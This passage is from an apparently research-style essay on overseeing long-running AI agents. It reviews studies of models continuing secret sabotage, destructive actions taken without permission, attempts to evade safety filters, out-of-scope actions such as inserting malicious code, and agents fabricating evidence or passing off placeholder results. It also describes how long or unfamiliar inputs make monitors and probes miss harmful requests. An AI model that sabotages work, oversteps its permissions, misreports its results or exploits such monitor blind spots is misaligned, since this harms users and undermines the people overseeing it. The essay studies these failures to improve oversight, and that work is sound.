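Models may recognise a test more from the nature of the task than from any flaw in the simulation. Souly and colleagues found that older models could barely distinguish AISI's simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks, but could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a real task with equally high stakes would probably make the models just as suspicious.

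A harder objection is that the models may be role-playing. Language models are good at continuing a text in character. If the record shows an agent secretly undermining research, the most natural continuation is for the agent to keep doing so, and a model could write that without having that aim itself. Even the mismatch between reasoning and output might be imitation, because AISI measured it only where the history already contained reasoning about sabotage.

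The large differences between models don't establish whether a model continues the sabotage because it is role-playing or because it shares the saboteur's aim. Mythos 5 may stay in character more readily than Opus 4.8. A more direct test would present the same history openly as another agent's work. If role-play is the cause, the model should continue much less often, since it would no longer be continuing its own character. If the model shares the saboteur's aim, it should continue about as often as before.

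Whether the model is role-playing would make little practical difference to the people relying on the research, because the agent's commands take effect either way. It matters more for predicting sabotage, because a model that sabotages only to stay in character would not be expected to start when its history contains no sabotage.

The artificial set-up also has real counterparts. Agents take over unfinished work from other agents, and after compaction an agent continues from a summary that may contain an earlier breach. AISI also describes ways a model could end up with a misaligned history of its own. It might misread what the user wants and discover this only later, take small liberties that grow into larger ones, or encounter a context that changes its behaviour.

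A misaligned agent could use prefills to spread its behaviour to other agents. At the 14% rate for Mythos 5, active sabotage would continue through three independent handovers only about 0.3% of the time. But the original damage would remain unless a later agent repaired the files.

### A model's own first deviation

A continuation rate describes what a model does after a breach and doesn't measure how often it commits one. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says it is unclear whether they are.

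The unprompted test is more direct, but it can only rule out fairly high rates of sabotage. If each of the 297 scenarios ran once and the runs were independent, finding no sabotage would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A model that sabotaged one in a thousand such tasks would still pass about 74% of the time. These percentages apply only to tasks like the ones AISI chose.

Evidence from actual use covers far more cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. But a long run can contain hundreds of outputs, so the share of runs affected could be much higher, as much as 2% at 200 outputs per run. The figure also excludes anything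 the monitoring missed.

Breaches can be far more common under other conditions. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs of the cyber tests mentioned earlier. AISI had also switched off misuse filters for these tests, but it had not given the agents a history of misbehaviour. The most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

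To study how such breaches begin in ordinary coding work, Anthropic collected real sessions in which its models had done something destructive without proper permission, such as deleting files or changing a production database. It then cut each session just before that action and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to act destructively, and both were more likely to than Opus 4.8. Such behaviour is rare in ordinary use, where Anthropic flags only 1% to 2% of sessions.

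Models acted destructively more often when they continued sessions that they had produced themselves. Anthropic attributes this to selection. A session enters the collection only because a model was destructive in it, which favours situations where that model is likely to be destructive. If $q$ is the model's chance of acting destructively at a given point, then its average rate when it repeats its own flagged sessions is

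$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}$$

which is never lower than its ordinary average, $E[q]$. Suppose a model acts destructively half the time in 1% of situations and never in the rest. Its ordinary rate is 0.5%, but its rate in the flagged sessions is 50%. To reduce this bias, Anthropic took sessions from several models and averaged the results.

The same selection effect occurs whenever a model commits a breach itself, because it is then probably in a situation where it is prone to that kind of breach. AISI's continuation test lacks this effect because another model wrote the histories, so the measured rates may understate how often a model continues a breach it began itself.

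## Whether monitors become less accurate after an unusual step

Long unattended runs usually rely on a monitor to notice breaches so that someone can correct them. Most monitors are trained models too, so a step outside the agent's training data may also be outside the monitor's.

### Covariate shift in the monitor

A monitor is a classifier. It reads an input $x$, such as the record so far plus a proposed action, and labels the action harmful or harmless. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in the developer's tests, $Q$ the distribution in use, and $e(x)$ the probability that the monitor is wrong on input $x$. If the right label for a given input is the same in both settings, the increase in error is

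$$\text{err}_Q - \text{err}_P = \sum_x e(x)\,\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) \le \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)$$

The inequality holds because $e(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The worst case is a monitor that is wrong on every input more common in use than in testing, and right on all others. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which equals 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no inputs.

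The error in use can therefore differ from the test error by at most this distance, in either direction. One step may be enough to increase the distance, because a shift in a single step can change the distribution of whole runs and of the states they visit, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Suppose a monitor errs on 2% of familiar states and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Its tests contained only familiar states, but in use 10% of states are unfamiliar. The distance is then 0.1, if the familiar states are otherwise distributed as they were in the tests, so the error can be at most 12%. It is actually

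$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 5.8\%$$

That may look tolerable. But harmful steps may be concentrated in the unfamiliar states, since an agent is more likely to do damage once its situation has stopped making sense. If 80% of harmful steps occur there, and the same error rates apply to them, the monitor misses

$$0.2 \times 0.02 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 32.4\%$$

The overall error rate hides this because harmful steps are rare. With 100 harmful steps in 100,000, the counts are:

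| | Familiar states | Unfamiliar states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Harmful steps missed | 0.4 | 32 | 32 |
| Harmless steps | 89,980 | 9,920 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 3,968 | 5,768 |

Only about one alarm in 86 is real. A developer who raised the alarm threshold to reduce the reviewers' workload would miss even more of the harmful steps.

The example assumes that the monitor's false alarms and misses are equally frequent. If all its errors in unfamiliar states were false alarms, it would miss nothing there. How a deviation affects oversight therefore depends on which kind of error it causes, and studies that report a single accuracy figure don't show which kind that is.

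### Probes on long and unfamiliar inputs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Running one takes very little extra compute, because the model produces that activity anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

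| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
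| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +10, every other token scores −1, and a positive average raises an alarm. A 200-token request in a 1,000-token prompt gives an average of +1.2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request gives an average of almost −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but its weights must still add up to 1 across the whole prompt, so a huge amount of ordinary text can outweigh the request.

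Using only the highest scores removes the dilution but lets any stretch of harmless text set off a false alarm. The design selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. On long prompts, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

Other shifts remained difficult. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that emerged gradually over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of them, respectively. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may be part of the reason. Missing gradual attacks is a worrying weakness for agent monitoring, because agent runs also build up over many turns.

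Combining the two kinds of classifier gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones, about 8% at the best setting, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. But if the probe gives an unfamiliar input a confidently low score, it doesn't pass that input on.

Kramár and colleagues tested requests to a model and did not study whether a probe could flag a run partway through. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, tested probes on complete agent runs from six safety benchmarks. They measured macro-F1, the average of a score for detecting unsafe runs and a score for recognising safe ones. Random guessing gets about 50% when safe and unsafe runs are equally common. A linear probe averaged 80.7% when its training included other runs from the same benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn,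 it averaged 62.6% on the omitted benchmark. A more elaborate probe fell from 86.2% to 65.7%.

The drop was 9.6 points on one benchmark (from 95.0% to 85.4%) and 35.8 points on another (from 77.5% to 41.7%). Harder test data can't explain most of it, because the best existing guard model, a separate model that labels runs as safe or unsafe, scored about the same on both sets of test runs (62.3% on the first and 61.1% on the second).

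This is better evidence about strangeness than the Gemini study, because the new benchmarks brought new tasks and tools as well as new text. But benchmarks also differ in what they count as unsafe, and no probe can be trained in advance for a changed definition. The type of harm also matters, because a probe direction fitted to openly harmful content was worse at ranking cases of unsafe tool use, such as a payment the user never authorised, and vice versa.

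Some probes generalize better to unfamiliar inputs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on varied real ones, with an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it stays the same if every score falls by the same amount on unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold will then miss more positive cases.

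### Language-model monitors on longer sessions

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven language models as monitors for a service with many customers. Each monitor had to decide whether an agent had revealed another customer's data. It received two runs of the same request and a simple rule to block the answer if the agent's stated value differed between them. Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns by adding ordinary tool calls and results around the value.

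Five of the seven monitors stayed level or improved by up to 9 percentage points as sessions got longer. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points. They were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, although no individual monitor did. A developer would have to test its own monitor on sessions as long as those it will be used on.

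The sessions were synthetic, the models are now old, and comparing two values is much easier than judging whether an agent's conduct is acceptable. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that judges that search finished runs for the critical mistake also have trouble when the runs are long.

Neither Xu nor Kramár and colleagues tested the effect of a deviation, because the text they added was ordinary. An agent's record can be long but familiar, as when it makes 300 routine edits, or short but unusual, as when it prints a file byte by byte at step 3. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can read at once, and how unusual a record is can vary independently of both.

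In real runs, the record tends to get stranger as it gets longer. In the run with the deleted configuration file, most of the 40 steps are failed repairs that the agent would not have attempted without the deletion. If a monitor did badly on the last ten steps, the cause could be either the length of the record or its unusual content.

### Whether unusual behaviour is easier to notice

A step's unfamiliarity might also help a monitor. In the worked example, a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar step would catch all 80 harmful steps among them, but it would also raise 9,920 false alarms. Agents in trouble also leave visible signs, such as repeated commands and strings of error messages. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) used loops and similar signs as warnings. In failed runs that triggered a warning, agents used on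 average 47% to 64% of their tokens after the first warning, depending on task difficulty, so there was often time to react.

Problems in the environment can also show up early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents corrupted tool results in some runs and found that simple features of the first tool interaction, including how many words the question and the result shared, helped predict failure. These features may be predictive partly because corrupted results look wrong, as we would expect if deviations are noticeable.

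Probes may detect trouble before it appears in behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict failure in a crafting game and a simulated shop from the internal activity of three small models. In the first round, classifiers that used only behaviour barely beat chance, while the probes already did as well as those classifiers did at their best. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 three steps before failure for a small model doing simulated household tasks, and 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected runs.

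These figures may largely reflect which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two coding tasks, one that an agent solved in nine out of ten attempts and another that it solved in one out of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a risk of 0.9 uses no information about what the agent does.

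Ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all of a task's runs get the same score.

In general, if a fraction $w$ of the pairs compare runs by the same model on the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

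In the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was below 0.0007, so the pooled figure reflects almost nothing about whether a monitor can tell a good run from a bad one on the same task. When they compared only runs on the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Their own probes averaged about 0.51 on two open models, and for one of these models they had enough data to rule out a score much above 0.55.

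Ruan and colleagues used different tasks for training and testing, but a probe can still detect that a new task is hard. Their results may also partly hold for small models. Failure was easier to predict in weaker agents, with a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Warnings also improved later in some runs. In a fixed group of Llama 3 runs, the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

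Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, comes closest to measuring unusual steps directly. Lee defined the usual path for a task as the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, and compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The two groups followed this path equally closely for the first half of the run and clearly differed only at the three-quarter mark. Runs that began with an uncommon tool succeeded 51% of the time, about as often as the rest, so an unusual first step did not predict failure.

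After a call to a tool off the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift, but a broken tool or a difficult task could also cause several off-path calls in a row. The measure also leaves out the contents of each call, so deleting the wrong file with the usual tool would count as staying on the path.

Agents' own uncertainty also becomes a useful warning only late in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, and did so 8.5 times per run on the set of questions that was hardest to search. Low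 confidence halfway may therefore concern an approach the agent is about to drop, and a change of direction that looks like a problem can put the run back on course.

Other mistakes are harder to detect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that 21% of runs contained at least one action that the software couldn't parse. Those errors are easy to detect, but the paper describes the others as spreading silently through steps that look normal in isolation. *PASTABench* (2026) reports that guard models that judge each decision separately have particular trouble with harm that builds up from harmless-looking actions.

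A suspicious history can cause a monitor to raise a false alarm. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) examined the errors of a guardrail built on GPT-4o. In 13 cases, the guardrail misclassified an authorised file deletion as sabotage. In three others, it flagged a step because the agent's earlier task was malicious, even though the agent had refused or stopped at that step. A monitor like this could block an agent's attempt to repair its own breach.

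### What developers monitor now

Kramár and colleagues write that using separate classifiers to check requests or responses is standard for the most capable models. Running a second model of similar size over everything could double the cost, so Google now uses probes to screen for misuse in its user-facing Gemini products. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, by contrast, checks actions during the run.

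### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same monitor on comparable steps before and after a deviation. Some of the labels needed for such a test already exist. *StepSafe* (2026) marks the earliest sign of trouble in an unsafe run, the first unsafe action, and the point of harm. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that the agent never corrects to separate sound beginnings from runs already heading for failure.

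Comparing a monitor's accuracy before and after these points would not be enough. A run contains no unsafe actions before the first one, so a monitor can raise false alarms there but can't miss any unsafe actions. Later steps also come with longer records.

A better experiment would copy a recorded run at, say, step 10 and continue it in two ways. In one copy, the agent opens a source file normally. In the other, it prints the file byte by byte, which is unusual but harmless. The researchers would make the two records equally long and add the same $k$ routine steps to each. Then they would insert the same test action in both copies, either a harmful one, such as uploading customer records to a public website, or a harmless one, such as uploading a test report to the team's server. The same monitor would judge both copies with the same threshold. The effect on misses is

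$$D(k) = P(\text{miss} \mid \text{unusual step}, k) - P(\text{miss} \mid \text{usual step}, k)$$

with a matching difference for false alarms. Small values of $k$ would show the immediate effect, and larger ones how long it lasts. Adding more routine steps to both copies would measure the effect of length separately. If the unusual step doubled the miss rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 harmful actions per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

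The researchers would need to choose steps that are rare in the monitor's training data, not just in the agent's. They would also need a separate test for changes to the environment that the record doesn't show. More varied training data would not help a monitor with those changes, but access to the missing information would.

Steps that researchers write into a record may look artificial. Using deviations that agents make on their own would avoid this, but agents may deviate more often on hard tasks. Researchers would therefore need to compare each of these runs with one in which the same agent attempted the same task without deviating.

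## Whether judges can find the first mistake in a finished run

A judge that reads a finished run has an advantage over a live monitor because it can see what each step led to. The judge can grade the run's outcome or each step, but only grading each step shows where the run first went wrong.

### What an outcome grade hides

In the run with the deleted configuration file, a grader that runs the test the agent edited at step 39 records a success. A grader with its own copy of the original test records a failure, but its verdict doesn't show that the trouble began at step 6.

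The end of a run is often just as uninformative. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looks correct, which they call silent failure. But about 91% of all steps in their data are correct, so one would usually expect a correct last step. The last step of a failed run is wrong somewhat more often than steps elsewhere, but too rarely to flag most failed runs.

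Some agents also disguise their failures. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of coding and terminal runs by five models. On tasks that no model could solve, agents often fabricated evidence or presented placeholder outputs as real results.

Even a judge that reads the whole run can fail to recognize which details matter. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. The other never made that comparison on the real database, and failed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both runs from 1 to 5, it gave them the same score in 88 of 100 trials. It noticed that the agents had tested their work differently but treated the difference as minor.

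### The TRAVERSE benchmark

Rahman and colleagues built TRAVERSE, a test of judges, from their annotated runs. It contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 labelled steps, and 885 of the runs contain a mistake. A judge receives the task and the full record but isn't told whether the run succeeded. It must name the step with the first mistake or answer that there is none.

The table shows how often six frontier judges named the right step in runs with a mistake, and how often they came within three steps of it:

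| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 | Biology, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
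| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |

A low score can mean that the judge chose the wrong step or that it reported no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in only 31.7% of the faulty software runs, so its exact score could not have exceeded 31.7%. When it did report one, it named the right step about 23% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's 27% but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%.

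### False alarms and missed mistakes

On software runs, GPT-5.5 leans toward reporting a mistake, while Opus 4.6 leans toward reporting none. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the runs with a mistake, but the published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 55% of those without one. Opus 4.6 caught 32% and wrongly flagged about 17%. These biases vary with the type of run. On computer-use runs, Opus 4.6 caught 92% and wrongly flagged about half of the clean runs, while GPT-5.5 caught 98% and wrongly flagged about 80%.

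Some of these alarms may be reasonable. If the benchmark counts any failed runs without a decisive mistake as clean, a judge loses credit for noticing that those runs failed.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. Their measure of detection is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags). The best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. But a judge that flagged every run would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share $s$ of runs with a mistake. Its score would be

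$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

Mistakes occur in 51% of software runs and 75% of computer-use runs, so flagging every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%. The best judges barely beat that rule, which involves no reading. In biology, GPT-5.5 scored 80.0%, well above the 54.3% from flagging every run.

### Why longer runs are harder

The judges located mistakes best in the biology runs, which are also the shortest. The median faulty run has between 9 and 10 steps in biology and 23 in software engineering. At those lengths, a random guess would be right about 11% of the time in biology and 4% in software engineering, and the best judge is right about six times as often in both domains. Rahman and colleagues report that within each domain, the judges also miss by the most steps on the longest runs, though longer runs leave room for larger misses.

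Length matters partly because a judge has more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects each correct step with probability $f$, and recognises the first mistake with probability $c$ if it gets that far. If the mistake is at step $m$, and the judge's errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{exact}) = (1-f)^{m-1}\,c$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $c = 70\%$, the judge is right 63% of the time if the mistake is at step 3, 36% at step 14 and 16% at step 30. Accuracy falls this way even if nothing about the later steps is unfamiliar.

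False alarms are probably only part of the problem. If GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct steps, it would flag 55% of clean software runs of median length and get through 13 correct steps without a false alarm about 74% of the time. Its actual score of 21.9% then suggests that it recognises the first mistake only about 30% of the time when it reaches it. This estimate is rough because false alarms tend to cluster in particular runs.

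*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges grade single steps and how well they locate the first error. It used 1,000 runs in which agents answered research questions or used software tools. People labeled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral (including reasonable exploration that leads nowhere) or incorrect. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking enabled, graded 81.6% of steps correctly and got the first error right in 65.8% of runs.

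On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, and accuracy on the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7. Part of this difference comes from how the two are measured. Under the labelling rule, later steps that depend on an error also count as incorrect until the agent corrects it. If every step from step 8 onward in a 20-step run is incorrect and the judge notices only at step 11, it mislabels three steps. It still scores 85% on single steps but gets no credit for finding the first error.

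The 65.8% is also not comparable with the TRAVERSE scores. It includes runs without errors, where a judge gets full credit for reporting none, and the average run has fewer than nine steps. The judges' biases differ too. Those that Fan and colleagues examined most closely too often labeled steps correct, especially neutral ones.

### How Scout learned to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters and is far smaller than frontier models. They trained it on 1,904 terminal and software runs and kept the biology runs for testing.

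The human labels mark which steps are wrong but don't include reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write an analysis of each run. They kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels and trained Scout to imitate them. In a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

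Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a run that contains a mistake, the reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout reports that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a run without mistakes, Scout earns the 0.7 only if it labels every step correct, and the 0.3 if it reports no mistake.

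Suppose 3 of a run's 30 steps are wrong. Multiplying the two shares gives quite different rewards from averaging them:

| Scout's labels | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step incorrect | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| One mistake found, no false alarms | 100% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two mistakes found, three false alarms | 89% | 67% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

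If the reward were an average, Scout would get half the credit for approving every step. That habit is hard to train away because most steps are correct. If Scout were rewarded only for a perfect set of labels, one wrong label in 30 steps would mean no reward, so it would rarely earn one to learn from.

The product is also zero until Scout finds at least one real mistake. If all four analyses miss, the product is zero for each, so it gives training nothing to compare. The $v$ term helps by giving some credit for recognising that a run contains a mistake, even if Scout picks the wrong step.

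Scout located failures far better than the frontier judges in a test set of 258 terminal and software runs that it had not trained on. The skill carried over to the biology runs, which suggests that Scout learned more than the conventions of one domain. Some of the improvement may still come from learning the annotators' habits, such as whether they blame a false assumption or the command that acted on it.

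### Choosing among several attempts

A judge can also improve results by choosing among several attempts at the same task. Rahman and colleagues tested this with runs that Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had collected, five by Claude Opus 4.6 on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| How the run is chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% |
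| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% |
| Method of Kwok and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% |
| Scout | 90.2% |

Choosing with Scout solved seven or eight more tasks than a single attempt, but only three or four more than the method of Kwok and colleagues, which needs no training. That method averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of using only the most likely score, so it can separate runs that would otherwise tie. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, choosing with Scout solved 78.0%, while the models' single attempts solved between 75.6% and 76.8%.

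Automatic tests determine whether the chosen run succeeded, so these results don't depend on the annotators' opinions. But Scout grades outcomes by choosing the run it rates most likely to be correct, so it could choose well without finding where the other runs went wrong.

Choosing among attempts also can't help when every attempt has failed. In a later experiment, Kwok and colleagues raised success from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs per task, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

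### Disagreement about which step came first

Exact-match scoring marks a judge wrong whenever it differs from the human label, but people also disagree about where a run first went wrong. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, the kappa of 0.73 on the position of the first mistake corresponds to roughly 74% agreement, if two annotators would pick the same step by chance about 5% of the time. Human disagreement can therefore explain some of the judges' errors, but probably not most.

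The near-miss scores overstate how well judges find the first mistake. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, GPT-5.5's score on software runs rises from 21.9% to 48.7%. But that window covers up to seven steps, and a random guess in a 23-step run would fall inside it about 28% of the time. GPT-5.5 still misses in more than half of the runs, including the 18% in which it reports no mistake.

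The annotators also had more information than the judges. Annotators for *CodeTracer*, a source of TRAVERSE's software and terminal runs, worked backwards from the failing test. They had the reference solution, could check unclear cases in the environment, and saw how other models had approached the same task. A TRAVERSE judge has only the task and the record of one run. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore be due to the models having less information rather than weaker judgment.

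Annotators may have agreed partly because they saw the same model suggestions. Fan and colleagues checked this by having a new group label 100 runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. The suggestions may have raised agreement a little, but they don't seem to have determined the labels.

The question of which step caused a failure can also have two good answers. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had a language model trace each failure to its origin, the earliest error that led to it. In 37 of 88 runs, the origin came before the step that human annotators had called decisive, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose an agent deletes a file at step 6, could still restore it from version control, and then erases the version history at step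 20. Step 6 is the origin, but correcting step 20 could also have saved the run.

Human labelers can also miss causes outside the agents' decisions. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the lead agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the labelers blamed a different agent.

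*REFLECT* checks a suspected mistake without relying on agreement by changing the suspected step, replaying the run, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Since agents often behave differently on a second attempt, a convincing test would also replay the run several times without the change.

### Unfamiliar states or a hard reading task

These results could mean that judges struggle with the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake, or simply that long records are hard to read. Every step before the first mistake is correct, so the mistake often happens in a fairly ordinary state, and the unfamiliar states usually come later. Those later states could distract the judge, but they could also help by showing what the mistake caused.

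The best evidence that judges miss mistakes because of how they read a run comes from experiments that change only how they read it. Li and colleagues organised each run as a tree that separates read-only steps from state-changing ones. GPT-5's F1 for finding the incorrect steps rose from 18.8% to 48.0%, although it processed about half as many tokens. On the hardest runs, F1 rose from 17.2% to 40.1%.

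*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect on TRAIL, a set of 148 runs in which people had marked 841 errors. When GPT-5.4 read each run in one go, 29% of the locations it flagged in research tasks and 7% in software tasks matched a marked error. When the researchers' system used the same model to judge each model call and tool call separately, and added checks of the whole run, the figures were 82% and 86%. This measure ignores errors that the judge never flags, so it doesn't show that the system found most of the marked errors. The researchers work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools.

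Newer models also benefit from reading a run in parts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a judge that investigates a run over several sessions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge beat the best alternative by 18 percentage points at locating errors in TRAIL's research tasks, but cost two to three times as much. Using GPT-5.6 Terra, it still beat the alternatives running on Sol, at about half their cost. *SAFARI* gives judges tools to search a run because loading everything at once spreads a model's attention too thinly.

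If unfamiliar states were the main obstacle, presenting the same events differently should help much less than it does. Scout's success doesn't show whether they are the main obstacle, because its training both made it familiar with the aftermath of mistakes and gave it practice reading long records.

A direct test would give judges three versions of the same run. One would stop just after the first mistake, another would continue with what really happened, and the third would continue for the same length with routine steps. If judges did worse with the real continuation than with the routine one, length could not be the reason.

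## Training agents on the situations their own mistakes create

When a student model learns only from a stronger teacher's runs, its training data contains few of the situations its own mistakes will create. Developers often make this problem worse by keeping only successful runs, which removes many of the teacher's mistakes and repairs.

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The task was to buy a black wall lamp for under $100. The teacher clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed the error and went back to search again. A student trained on successful runs could complete this task from the beginning. But when the researchers started it on the table lamp's page, it failed to go back.

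Students also drift away from their teachers as a run continues. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two students trained on its runs. At every turn, they converted each model's history into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how far the students' histories were from the teacher's. The gap shrank slightly until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30, then grew more slowly. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close together, so the growth doesn't simply reflect runs spreading out over time. But the measure also counts harmless differences, such as a student taking another valid route.

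### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples. The procedure of Ross and colleagues repeats five steps:

1. Run some tasks with a mixture of teacher and student. In round $i$, the teacher chooses each action with probability $\beta_i$, and the student chooses it otherwise.
2. Ask the teacher for the right action in every state the run visits, including those where the student acted.
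3. Add each state and the teacher's answer to a growing dataset.
4. Retrain the student on the whole dataset.
5. Reduce the teacher's share, $\beta_i$, and begin the next round.

In symbols, with $\pi^*$ for the teacher, $\hat{\pi}_i$ for the current student and $D$ for the dataset:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$
$$D \leftarrow D \cup \{(s, \pi^*(s)) : s \text{ visited by } \pi_i\}$$

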